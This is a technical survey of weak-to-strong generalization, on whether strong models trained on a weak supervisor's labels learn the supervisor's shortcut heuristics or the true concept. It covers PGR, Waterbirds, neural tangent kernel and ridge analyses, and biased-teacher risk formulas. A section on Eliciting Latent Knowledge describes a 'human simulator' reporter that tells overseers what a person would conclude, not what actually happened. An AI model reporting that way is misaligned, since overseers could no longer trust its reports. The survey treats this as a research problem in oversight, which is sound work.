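# When strong models learn the shortcuts behind a weak supervisor's labels

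## What a student can learn from labels made by a shortcut

Weak-to-strong training means training an AI model, the strong student, on labels from a weak supervisor, which is less able at the task than the student. The supervisor may be a fixed rule, a small model or a person in a hurry. The student has already learned a great deal in pretraining, usually from a very large body of text or images, and the new labels adapt it to one task. Any label from the weak supervisor, right or wrong, is a weak label.

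Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this arrangement into a standard experiment at OpenAI. They wanted to study how people could supervise future AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. As a stand-in, they trained a small language model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The student might simply copy the small model, mistakes included, but the researchers hoped it would do better, because a large pretrained model should already represent many tasks well internally. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether the code does what the user asked. On this view, the supervisor only has to bring out abilities the student already has.

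Every labeling task has a target concept, the property that the labels are meant to record, such as whether a review is favorable. A supervisor that labels by a shortcut uses a labeling heuristic, a rule that turns a cue into a label. A cue is a surface feature that tends to occur with the target concept without defining it, such as a keyword, the length of a text, or the background of a photograph. The heuristic and the target concept give the same answer most of the time. Examples where they differ are called conflict cases, and only these can show whether a student has learned the heuristic or the target concept.

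### A worked example

A supervisor might label each of 1,000 film reviews positive if it contains any word from a short list ("wonderful", "superb", "loved") and negative otherwise. If these labels match the true sentiment in 800 reviews, the other 200 are conflict cases. For example, "Nothing wonderful about it" gets a positive label, and a warm review that uses none of the listed words gets a negative one.

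A student that learns the word rule agrees with every weak label and, like its supervisor, is right about sentiment 80% of the time. A student that learns sentiment is right every time but agrees with only 80% of the labels. A student might also mix the two, following the word rule on 100 of the conflict cases and the true sentiment on the other 100, which gives it 90% agreement and 90% accuracy.

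Burns and colleagues score such outcomes by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy that the same strong model reaches when it trains on true labels. Here it is 100%, so the gap is 20 percentage points.

| What the student learned | Agreement with weak labels | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
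| The word rule | 100% | 80% | 0 |
| Sentiment | 80% | 100% | 1 |
| The word rule on half of the conflict cases, sentiment otherwise | 90% | 90% | 0.5 |

Ranking the students by agreement with the weak labels gives the opposite order from ranking them by accuracy. A developer who has only weak labels and holds some back as a test set would therefore pick the student with a PGR of zero.

PGR alone does not show whether a student has learned the word rule. A student could get all 200 conflict cases right and make 100 unrelated mistakes on the other 800 reviews. Its accuracy would be 90% and its PGR 0.5, the same as for the half-and-half student in the table, even though it had not learned the word rule at all. Its 70% agreement with the labels would reveal the difference. PGR is also unreliable when there is hardly any gap to recover. EleutherAI, a research group that ran its own weak-to-strong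 experiments, found positive PGR on all but four of its datasets. It left those four out of its further results because the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 on them.

### True labels and heuristic labels

Research on shortcuts in machine learning is older than weak-to-strong training, and most of it uses datasets with correct labels. A good example is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built to study shortcuts in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the cue. According to the dataset notes in *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the training images in each class show the bird on its usual background. The rest, about 240 of the 4,795 images, form the minority groups, the examples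 where the usual link between cue and true label is broken. Only 56 of them show waterbirds on land.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on these data, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% on the group it handled worst. They found the same pattern in a dataset of sentence pairs, where crowdworkers had tended to use words such as "never" and "nothing" when writing contradictions. A language model trained on those pairs scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group.

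A network can rely on a cue even when the labels are evidence against it. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the label in only 95% of the training images, while the bird predicts it in all of them. The 240 or so images where the background is wrong are all evidence for using the bird instead.

Now suppose a rule labeler, a supervisor that applies a fixed heuristic to every example, labels the same photographs and writes "waterbird" wherever it finds water. The background then predicts every label, and the bird predicts 95% of them. In the 240 images where the bird and background disagree, the label now matches the background, so a student that classifies by the bird is marked wrong on each of them.

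With these labels, learning the shortcut can give a lower training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) than learning the concept. In the review example, a student that follows the word rule with full confidence can bring cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, to zero. A student that goes only by sentiment does best by giving 80% probability to the label that matches the sentiment, which leaves an average loss of about 0.50 per review (in natural-log units, assuming that the word list misleads equally often on good and bad reviews). With true labels, the two students' losses would be swapped. Results on ordinary shortcut datasets therefore do not carry over directly to weak supervision, because the labels in those datasets fit the concept better than the shortcut.

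Some remedies also fail to carry over. Sagawa and colleagues group the training images by background and label, then train the model to reduce the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. With a strong penalty on large weights, this method reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training with the same penalty. Under the rule labeler, the groups that matter would be empty, because no image with a land background would be labeled "waterbird".

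None of this shows what a real student will learn. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student trained to fit weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero, but that actual training uses limited data and few passes over it. Under those limits, what the student learns depends a good deal on how easily it can extract each feature (the feature's availability) and how reliably that feature indicates the training labels (its predictivity). Pretraining may have made sentiment very easy to extract, but a listed word is easy to extract too.

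### Rules, models and people

The loss favors the shortcut most clearly when a fixed rule assigns the labels, because the rule follows the shortcut in every case where it conflicts with the correct answer. Other supervisors follow the shortcut less consistently.

A biased teacher model relies on a cue when labeling examples because that cue went with the true label in its training data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, model such a teacher formally. The teacher first trains on a small set of examples with true labels, some fraction of which belong to a minority group. It then labels a larger set, where the minority fraction may be different, and the student sees only those labels. Their example is telling cows from camels when cows mostly stand in pastures and camels in deserts. The core feature is the animal, which determines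 the true label. The group feature is whether the background is typical for that animal. In their model, the teacher's internal representation mixes the two features, while the student's partly separates them.

Such a teacher gets some of the conflict cases right and others wrong, and it also makes mistakes unrelated to the background. If the Waterbirds network labeled new images with the same mix of backgrounds, the bird would match 97.3% of its labels and the background would match at most 96.3%. (No group has an error rate above 40%, so wrong labels on the unusual 5% of images can make up at most 2% of the total.) That is close to a tie, whereas the background matches 100% of the rule labeler's labels and the bird matches 95%. The teacher's own function fits its labels perfectly, but it is too complicated to describe briefly.

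A human rater may use the shortcut only some of the time, reading clear reviews properly and falling back on the word list when a review is ambiguous. If 150 of the 200 conflict cases are clear and 50 are ambiguous, the rater labels the 150 correctly and the 50 by the list. Sentiment then matches 950 of the 1,000 labels, and the word rule matches only 850. But a third rule matches all 1,000 by using sentiment where the rater finds the review clear and the word list where the rater does not. To learn this rule, the student has to predict which reviews the rater finds hard, including any that the student itself would find easy.

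A rater who uses the cue only when the case is hard is best read as a simplified limiting case of real raters. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, asked 73 crowdworkers to write difficult reading-comprehension questions and collected 1,225 of them. They looked for traces of low effort, such as little time spent, text copied from the passage, or a correct answer that always came first in the list of options. These traces correlated moderately with the workers' scores on a psychological test of the tendency to give quick, intuitive, wrong answers. Models trained on questions from the workers who took the most shortcuts generalized worse, so the habit did carry over into the data and then into the models. But the difficulty of the passage was not a simple predictor of when a worker would take a shortcut. The workers were also writing questions, so applying these findings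 to labeling is an assumption.

### Why the kind of error matters

A supervisor that knows the true sentiment of every review but flips one label in five at random is 80% accurate, like the word-list supervisor. No student can predict the random flips on new reviews, so a student can expect to match at most 80% of this supervisor's labels there, which it does by judging sentiment correctly. The flips slow learning, and a model that trains long enough can memorize them for the reviews it has seen, but a student can't learn another rule from them, as it can from the word-list supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues call their own weak supervisors' errors "instance-dependent", meaning that the chance of a wrong label varies with the content of the example, and consider such errors much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

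The essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares the favorable case to a textbook full of typos. A student who considers only grammatical sentences cannot predict the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. But if every chapter misstated the same law of physics in the same way, the student would learn the misstatement.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, put this into a theorem for a simple class of students. Their student is linear: it can represent only a limited set of functions, and training projects whatever the supervisor supplies onto that set. The supervisor's error then splits into a part inside the set, e_in, and a part outside it, e_out. With error measured as mean square,

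supervisor's error = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

student's error = A + ‖e_in‖²

where A is the error that would remain even with true labels, because the student cannot represent the target exactly. The student inherits e_in in full and filters out e_out, and it beats its supervisor when ‖e_out‖² is larger than A. Accuracy fixes only the sum of the two parts. Li and Cai give an example with two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the large component of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent.

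A language model can easily represent "contains a word from this list", so almost all of the word-list supervisor's errors belong to the inherited part. The theorem covers linear learners with squared loss. Li and Cai note that it does not cover nonlinear fine-tuning, which is how most strong students train, so for those students the split is only a guide to what to expect.

### The human simulator

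The worry that a capable model will learn its supervisor's judgments instead of the truth predates these experiments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates it with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People supply the reporter's training labels for simple scenes in which they can tell what happened.

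Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into terms that people use. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video. The two agree on the simple scenes. But when a thief has tampered with the camera so well that no viewer would notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is there.

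If people never make a labeling mistake, both reporters fit the training data equally well, and the student learns whichever one the learning process happens to favor. If people do make mistakes, the human simulator gets the lower loss because it reproduces them. According to the report, the simulator can copy any systematic error. A student that learns the word rule is also a simulator, but of a supervisor simple enough to describe in one line.

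The report treats labeling errors as secondary. It describes several promising ways to remove or tolerate them, and considers the tie under perfect labels the deeper obstacle. But it is discussing low error rates. It reasons that if training an honest reporter takes 10,000 examples, then training can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. The word-list supervisor mislabels one review in five, and a word list predicts all of its errors.

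*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that a predictor which forecasts scenes with people in them must already contain a model of how people behave, and that a reporter, the model trained to answer questions about what the predictor knows, could reuse it. The report doesn't rest its argument on this, because a reporter might learn to simulate people even without such a model to reuse. Burns and colleagues later called this possibility "imitation saliency" and listed it among the main differences between their experiments and the future problem of humans supervising models more capable than themselves. A concept is salient in a pretrained model when it is prominent enough in the model's representations that a little training brings it out. A model trained on human writing will probably have salient representations of what people think and say, including their errors, whereas nothing in pretraining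 prepared the students in these experiments to imitate a particular small model. Those students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but this result may overstate how well future models would do with human supervisors.

The 2025 essay adds that the advantage could also disappear between models if the weak model's output were common in the student's pretraining text, because the student could then imitate it easily. Human labeling heuristics are already common there. A language model has read many reviews and many readers' reactions to them, so it is probably far more familiar with the habit of taking "wonderful" for praise than with the odd mistakes of a small neural network.

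## Theory of which feature a network learns

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, studied how predictivity and availability together affect which features a network uses. They measure a feature's predictivity as the share of examples on which a guess from that feature alone matches the label. In the review example, this is 1 for the word list and 0.8 for sentiment. Availability is how easy a feature is to extract. It depends on the student as well as the data, so it cannot be measured by counting labels.

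### Two features in an artificial dataset

To vary the two properties separately, Hermann and colleagues generated their own data. For each example they picked a class, +1 or −1, and drew two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number came from a bell curve centered above zero for one class and equally far below zero for the other. The number's sign therefore predicts the class, and does so more reliably when the centers are further apart. They fixed the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and set the shortcut's at 0.9 or lower.

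They then mixed the two numbers into an input of 100 values. They multiplied each number by its own random direction and an amplification factor, then added the two results. A larger factor gives a feature a larger presence in the input, like an object that covers more of a photograph. In some experiments they also passed a feature through layers of a random network, which a model would have to undo to recover the feature.

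After training, they tested each model on 900 inputs that evenly covered the combinations of the two numbers. Let p_s be the share of these inputs on which the model's answer matches the sign of the shortcut, and p_c the share on which it matches the sign of the core feature. On such a balanced grid, their measure of reliance works out to

reliance = |2p_s − 1| − |2p_c − 1|

A model's reliance on the shortcut is +1 if it uses only the shortcut, −1 if it uses only the core feature, and 0 if it weighs them equally. Even the optimal classifier may use the shortcut to some extent, because the shortcut carries information about the class, so Hermann and colleagues define shortcut bias as the model's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

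When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, nonlinear networks relied more on the more amplified one, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear networks, whose layers only take weighted sums, were relatively unbiased. A single hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, was enough to produce the bias, and tanh units, which squash values into a fixed range, had the same effect.

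The researchers also proved a version of this for very wide networks with one hidden layer. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their amplification. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and distance between class centers. By that formula, a feature with a predictivity of 0.85 needs only about 24% more amplification to overtake one with a predictivity of 0.9. But the proof assumes very little spread within each class and uses an approximation to the ReLU network, and even then the difference first appears in a ninth derivative. The proof therefore establishes only the direction of the bias, and evidence about its size has to come from the experiments.

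Pretraining can change availability. Hermann and colleagues trained a new output layer on versions of Waterbirds, leaving the rest of the image network as it was after pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The network still relied more on the bird when the bird was larger or the background was noisier, but they concluded that pretraining had helped.

In all of these datasets, the core feature is at least as predictive as the shortcut, but the shortcut's greater availability pulls the network toward it. When a rule produces the labels, only greater availability of the concept could pull a student toward the concept. Availability can therefore override predictivity in a way that harms training on true labels but could help when the labels come from a heuristic.

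### Simplicity bias

Networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, and sometimes instead of them. Researchers call this simplicity bias, but they have no agreed definition of "simple". *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several candidates, including the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, the number of parameters a model needs to learn the function, and how well a linear readout can recover the feature before training. Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases. However, they may disagree for a pretrained student. For example, sentiment is a complicated function of the characters in a review, but a linear readout may recover it easily from a language model's internal representation.

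Paren tested predictivity against availability with parity features, where the label depends on whether a hidden half of the bits in a string contains an odd number of ones. A longer string makes the feature less available, and flipping some labels makes it less predictive. Paren trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and plain multilayer networks, all from scratch. The Transformers did better with flipped labels but worse with long strings. They also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

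In one experiment, an 8-bit feature with a predictivity of 0.85 competed with a second feature of 6 to 12 bits, whose predictivity varied from 0.5 to 1. With at least 80,000 training examples, both kinds of network learned to use the more predictive feature in every case, even when the other feature was moderately more available.

### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel gives a way to calculate availability. For two inputs, it measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Formally, it is the inner product of the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the network's parameters:

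K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

If K is large for two photographs with water in the background, then learning "waterbird" on one also pushes the other toward "waterbird".

Over a training set, the kernel is a table with one row and one column per example. Each eigenvector of this table is a pattern of outputs across the examples, and the network learns each pattern at its own rate. An eigenfunction extends such a pattern to inputs outside the training set. In a very wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training, so with squared-error loss the fraction of a pattern still unlearned at time t is e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the network has learned only about 26% of the slower pattern by the time it has learned 95% of the faster one.

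Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that shortcuts are the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. They analyze a linear network on clustered data in which most examples fit the shortcut and a few break it. Directions that point toward the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

Large clusters can also keep their advantage after training has converged. If the cluster centers lie at right angles to one another, the network's final weight on a cluster's direction has the size

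πm / (s² + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its center from zero, and s² is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters that hold 47.5% and 2.5% of the data, with m = 1. When s² = 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.02. When s² = 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.71, so most of the advantage disappears when the examples within each cluster are nearly identical. The imbalance between groups, which drives this result, is also central to the theorems of Liu and colleagues on biased teacher models.

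Lim and colleagues then measured how closely different labelings of real photographs matched the top eigenvectors of a pretrained image network. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the shortcut labeling matched them better than the true labels did. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because they chose the shortcut labeling based on the trained network's predictions. On the Waterbirds test set, those predictions agreed with the shortcut labeling about 83% of the time and with the true labels about 82%.

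If the kernel stays constant, it depends on the inputs and the network but not on the labels. Replacing true labels with heuristic ones therefore leaves its eigenvalues unchanged. The network learns each pattern at the same rate as before but converges toward a different function.

### Must the student learn the cue?

The argument that a student must learn a rule labeler's cue assumes that the student can represent the cue, that the training set contains enough conflict cases, and that training continues until the student fits them. Under these assumptions, a student that follows the concept will keep being updated until it fits the conflict cases. When there are enough of them, the easiest way to fit them all is to learn the rule that produced their labels, so the student will also follow the cue on new conflict cases.

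The student may be unable to represent the cue if the supervisor uses information that the student never sees. Suppose a rater labels reviews by the star rating printed beside them, and the student gets only the text. The student can only predict the stars from the text, mostly by judging sentiment. If the rater instead labels reviews with a word list, the student can learn that cue, because the words are in the text.

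If the cue and the concept never conflict in training, which one the network learns depends on how available each is. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) describes how this can help the student. Some examples contain both an easy pattern, which the weak model can use, and a hard pattern, which it can't. The weak model uses the easy pattern to label these examples correctly. The student can then learn the hard pattern from them and handle examples that contain only that pattern.

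With only a few conflict cases, a student might learn the concept and memorize the exceptions. It would then fit all of its training labels and still follow the concept on new reviews. Paren's experiments also showed that a network can fit labels without learning the rule behind them. In these experiments, five easy features each matched the label 60% of the time and one harder feature always matched it. With 8,000 training examples, the networks reached about 99.9% training accuracy but struggled to use the harder feature once it was 10 bits or longer. (When the easy features had only 2 bits each, this happened at 14 bits.)

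Memorizing wrong labels can harm the rest of the student's behavior. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a two-layer ReLU network that learns from a linear one. When data are scarce, the student may overfit its teacher's labels harmlessly or harmfully, depending on how many examples it has. The number of conflict cases a student needs also depends on how complicated the rule is, so no single number is enough in general. Paren's networks learned a 16-bit parity perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible inputs. A short word list is a much simpler rule for a language model, so 200 conflict cases among 1,000 reviews may well be enough for the model to learn it.

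Training may also stop before the student fits the conflict cases. The student will then have learned mostly the patterns with large eigenvalues, and if the concept is among them, the student may disagree with many wrong labels. Oh and colleagues find that when data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse again if training continues. A penalty on large weights can also keep a student from fitting the conflict cases.

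### An illustration with ridge regression

Ridge regression illustrates how large such a penalty has to be. It fits a weighted sum of features by minimizing squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights. The following calculation does not model any particular student.

Let the concept c and the cue h each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, with a positive correlation ρ between them. The rule labeler always gives the label h. Conflict cases make up (1 − ρ)/2 of the data, so ρ = 0.6 gives the 20% of the review example. The student predicts uc + vh and chooses the weights u and v to minimize

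E[(h − uc − vh)²] + αu² + βv²

where E denotes the average over examples. A low penalty stands for high availability. For instance, if a feature is ten times larger in the input, the student can get the same effect from a weight one tenth the size, which divides the penalty by 100.

Since c² = h² = 1 and E[ch] = ρ, the quantity to minimize is

(1 − v)² − 2ρu(1 − v) + u² + αu² + βv²

Setting its derivatives with respect to u and v to zero gives

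(1 + α)u = ρ(1 − v)

βv = (1 − v) − ρu

The first equation gives u = ρ(1 − v)/(1 + α). Substituting this into the second gives

v = (1 − v)(1 + α − ρ²) / (β(1 + α))

On a conflict case h = −c, so the student predicts (u − v)c and follows the concept when u is larger than v. Both weights contain the factor (1 − v)/(1 + α), which is positive whenever β is. Dividing by it turns the condition u > v into ρ > (1 + α − ρ²)/β, or

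β > (1 + α − ρ²)/ρ

With ρ = 0.6 and α = 0.01, the threshold is about 1.08.

| Penalty on the cue (β) | Weight on the concept (u) | Weight on the cue (v) | What the student follows on conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | The cue |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.39 | The cue |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.24 | The concept |

The network favors the concept only when the concept has a large advantage. When the two penalties are equal, the network always favors the cue. Even at β = 1, where the penalty on the cue is 100 times the penalty on the concept, it still narrowly favors the cue. In terms of amplification, the concept would have to be more than ten times as large in the input as the cue for the network to favor it. The concept needs less of an advantage when the supervisor makes fewer mistakes. With ρ = 0.9, conflict cases make up 5% of the data and the threshold falls to 0.22.

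The student that follows the concept also fits its training labels poorly. At β = 2, it predicts 0.69 times the label where cue and concept agree. Where they conflict, its prediction has the opposite sign from the label. With no penalty on the cue, v = 1 and u = 0, no matter how available the concept is.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a related result for inputs with many dimensions. Their data have two correlated features, and only the core feature (the concept) determines the labels. Without a penalty, the fitted model does not rely on the other feature on average, but a penalty makes it do so, which introduces a shortcut. If a cue determined the labels instead, by the same mathematics a penalty would make the model also rely on the concept. They also show that a very wide network with a random, fixed first layer behaves like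 penalized linear regression even without an added penalty.

Stopping training early can have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose that, in the two-feature example, both penalties are removed, the concept is amplified tenfold, and the student trains by small gradient steps from zero. Here u and v now stand for each feature's total effect on the prediction, and time is scaled so that v starts growing at a rate of 1. By time 0.03, u has reached 0.56 and v only 0.02, so the student follows the concept on conflict cases. At about time 0.74, v overtakes u. If training continues, v approaches 1 and u falls back to 0. The student first corrects the wrong labels and then learns them, much as Oh and colleagues describe.

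### How a student can correct its teacher

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze three ways in which a student can outperform its teacher. In the simplest, the teacher fits noise in its training data because its penalty is too small, and the student's penalty removes some of that noise. If the teacher already uses the best penalty or a larger one, a student of the same kind can't outperform it. This mechanism has little bearing on shortcuts, because the penalty treats all directions alike, so it doesn't specifically favor the concept over the cue.

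The mechanism closest to the ridge illustration gives the student a lower penalty in one direction, which it has learned in pretraining. Let ζ, a number from 0 to 1, measure how well this direction lines up with the true target. For large samples, Moniri and Hassani show that

student's error − teacher's error = Δ − ζ²D

where Δ is the difference when both use an ordinary penalty, and D is never negative. Good alignment can therefore make the student better than its teacher even when Δ is positive. In simulations with an optimally penalized teacher, students with a small ζ never outperformed it, while students with a large enough ζ did so for some penalties. So pretraining helps only if it has made the right direction cheap to use. A student that finds sentiment easy to use has this advantage over a word-list teacher, but a student that mainly finds the listed words easy to use does not.

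Moniri and Hassani's third mechanism involves a task with an easy part and a hard part. Their example is conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires vocabulary and grammar (easy, but specific to that language) and logical reasoning (hard, but useful in many tasks). After one gradient step on true labels, the teacher's weights align with the easy part but not the hard part. The student already has the hard part from pretraining, and one gradient step on the teacher's labels adds the easy part without removing the hard one. They warn that training too long on those labels could make the student forget the hard part.

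The theorem describes how the student's weights align with the two parts, not its accuracy. The easy part is something the student should learn, but an easily learned cue could pass from teacher to student in the same way. The student would then have the concept from pretraining and the cue from the labels. When the two conflict, the one it follows would depend on their relative strength, as in the ridge example.

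### What the simplified models leave out

The two-feature models give each feature a single level of availability, but in real reviews availability varies. Sentiment is easy to extract from plain praise and harder from sarcasm, so a student could follow the concept on some conflict cases and the cue on others. The ridge student follows the concept on either all of the conflict cases or none, because c and h have the same size in every example.

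The teachers in Moniri and Hassani's analysis also make different mistakes from a rule labeler. They fit noise or miss the hard part of a task, whereas a rule labeler applies a rule that contradicts the concept in a fifth of the cases. A student that can learn what its teacher missed may still copy its teacher's consistent errors.

Most of the theory assumes that the network's internal features stay fixed, or nearly so, and that training only reweights them. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes the features too, which can matter a good deal. Moniri and Hassani point out that Burns and colleagues got much larger gains when they updated the whole student than when they trained only a linear layer on top. If the features change, so does the kernel, and a cue that was hard to use at the start may become easy to use during training.

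Availability is also an assumed input to these theoretical models. Nobody knows what values of α and β would describe a large language model learning to classify reviews. Researchers have to test pretrained models to find out whether a listed word or the sentiment of the whole review is easier for such a model to use.

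## Theory and image experiments with a biased teacher model

Liu and colleagues used theory and tests on pretrained image models to study teachers that rely on a cue because of their own training data. They found that a student usually improves on such a teacher when the student's unlabeled data have the same mix of groups as the teacher's training data. The improvement shrinks as the two mixes become more different, even when the difference comes from balancing the student's data.

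### Cows, camels and three minority shares

In their cow-and-camel example, animals on atypical backgrounds, such as a cow in a desert, form the minority group, and the rest form the majority. Three sets of data each have their own minority share:

- η_l is the share in the labeled data that train the teacher.
- η_u is the share in the unlabeled data that the teacher labels for the student.
- η_t is the share in the test data.

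A test with η_t = 0.5 gives both groups equal weight, while η_t = 1 tests the minority group alone.

The core feature is a list of d_z numbers that describe the animal. The true label is a weighted sum of these numbers plus noise with variance σ_y², so the task in the theory is regression rather than classification. The group feature is a much shorter list of numbers that indicates whether the background is typical. Its average is zero in the majority group and nonzero in the minority group, and its variance is σ_ξ² in both.

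The group feature alone can't distinguish cows from camels, because both can stand on typical backgrounds. A model has to combine it with the animal feature to recover the background. If a cow is +1 and a camel is −1, and a typical background is +1 and an atypical one is −1, the product of the two features is +1 for every pasture and −1 for every desert.

The teacher's representation contains the core numbers, plus the product of each core number with each of p_T − 1 group numbers, for a total of p_T × d_z features. The student's representation has the same form, with p_S ≤ p_T in place of p_T. In this sense the teacher entangles the animal with the background and the student partly separates them. Liu and colleagues suggest that a strong model that learned about natural habitats in pretraining can encode "typical" simply, whereas a weaker model needs a less direct method, such as counting.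 Both representations include the core numbers on their own, so either model could learn to ignore the background.

The teacher fits n noisy true labels by least squares. The student then fits the teacher's outputs on N unlabeled examples in the same way.

### The two risk formulas

The risk here is the mean squared error beyond what the noise in the labels makes unavoidable. For the teacher, Liu and colleagues derive

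teacher's risk = σ_y²γ_z [ p_T + (η_t − η_l)²‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ² ]

where γ_z = d_z/n is the number of core features per labeled example and μ_T is the difference between the two groups' averages in the teacher's group feature. The factor in front grows with the label noise and shrinks as labeled data accumulate. Inside the brackets, p_T is the cost of fitting a large number of features to noisy labels. The other term is the cost of testing on a different mix of groups from the one in the teacher's training data, and it grows with the separation between the groups.

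For the student they derive

student's risk = σ_y²γ_z [ 1 + ‖Ξ‖² + ‖(η_u − η_l)μ_T + (η_t − η_u)Ξμ_S‖²/σ_ξ² + E ]

The matrix Ξ measures how much the two models' group features overlap, and is zero when they don't. The vector μ_S is the student's counterpart of μ_T. E is the added error from having only N unlabeled examples. It is proportional to d_z/N, so it is negligible when unlabeled data are plentiful.

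The sum 1 + ‖Ξ‖² replaces the teacher's p_T and is never larger. As in Li and Cai's theorem, the student filters out some of the teacher's errors, those in combinations of animal and background that the student's features cannot express. If the student had exactly the teacher's group features, η_u would cancel and the formula would reduce to the teacher's, apart from E, so the student gains only if it represents the groups differently.

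The arithmetic is easiest when the group features don't overlap (Ξ = 0), unlabeled data are plentiful, and the test is balanced. With p_T = 3, D for the squared group separation ‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ², and σ_y²γ_z as the unit of risk,

teacher's risk = 3 + (0.5 − η_l)²D

student's risk = 1 + (η_u − η_l)²D

| D | η_l | η_u | Teacher's risk | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
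| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The first two rows have the same teacher, but balancing the unlabeled data more than doubles the student's risk. In the third row, the student does worse than its teacher. According to these formulas, this happens with η_l = 0.4 and η_u = 0.1 whenever D is above 12.5(p_T − 1), which is 25 here.

### Why balancing only the unlabeled data can hurt

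A straight line fitted to noisy points is most accurate near the middle of the points and less accurate further out. Likewise, the teacher's fit is most accurate at the group feature's average value in the teacher's own training data, which is η_l times μ_T.

In the example, the student cannot see the teacher's group feature, so it learns the teacher's average behavior over the unlabeled data. That average lies at η_u times μ_T. When η_u equals η_l, the student copies the teacher at the point where the teacher is most accurate. Balancing the unlabeled data moves the average to a point where the teacher is less accurate. Making the teacher's labeled data more balanced would instead move the point where the teacher is most accurate.

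This student also has the same risk on both groups. With D = 10 and η_l = 0.1, the teacher's risk is 3.1 on typical images and 11.1 on atypical ones. The student's risk on both is 1.0 when it is trained with η_u = 0.1 and 2.6 with η_u = 0.5, so balancing the groups here makes the student less accurate without making it fairer. When the two models' group features do overlap, the student also learns some of the variation in the teacher's errors between groups, and the best η_u can differ from η_l. In one set of simulations with η_l = 0.1 and a balanced test, the best η_u rose from 0.10 to 0.34 as the squared separation in the student's own group feature rose from 0.1 to 10.

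Extra atypical images help a student classifier when their labels are good, but balancing the training set can hurt when the teacher labels those images badly. Suppose a teacher trained mostly on typical images mislabels 2% of typical images and 30% of atypical ones. If 5% of the unlabeled images are atypical, then atypical images with wrong labels make up 1.5% of the student's training set. In a balanced set, where half the images are atypical, they make up 15%.

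### A problem with the failure case

The third row of the table depends on a questionable step in the proofs. Liu and colleagues define the group feature as having different averages in the majority and minority groups. Under that definition, the average of its square contains η‖μ‖², since a fraction η of the examples contribute ‖μ‖² each. The proofs use η²‖μ‖² instead. This treats all examples as having the same average, shifted slightly toward the minority's, and so leaves out the variation between the two groups.

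The difference matters because variation in the group feature helps the teacher to estimate its effect. If the calculation keeps η, and the groups do not differ in the student's own group feature (μ_S = 0), the simplified formulas become

teacher's risk = 3 + (0.5 − η_l)(1 − 2η_l)D′

student's risk = 1 + (η_u − η_l)²D′

with D′ = D / (1 + η_l(1 − η_l)D).

For the first two rows, the teacher's risk is then about 4.7, and the student's is 1.0 with matched data and 1.8 with balanced data, so balancing still raises the student's risk. For the third row, the teacher's risk is about 3.1 and the student's is 1.3, so the student no longer does worse than its teacher. Under these assumptions, the student does at least as well as its teacher on a balanced test for every η_l and η_u between 0 and 0.5.

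The theory is therefore better evidence that mismatched data reduce the gain than that they can make it negative. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) provide some experimental support for the stronger claim in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They found that ordinary weak-to-strong training often left the student worse than its supervisors when the data distribution changed. But they studied distribution shift in general, which covers much more than a change in the minority share.

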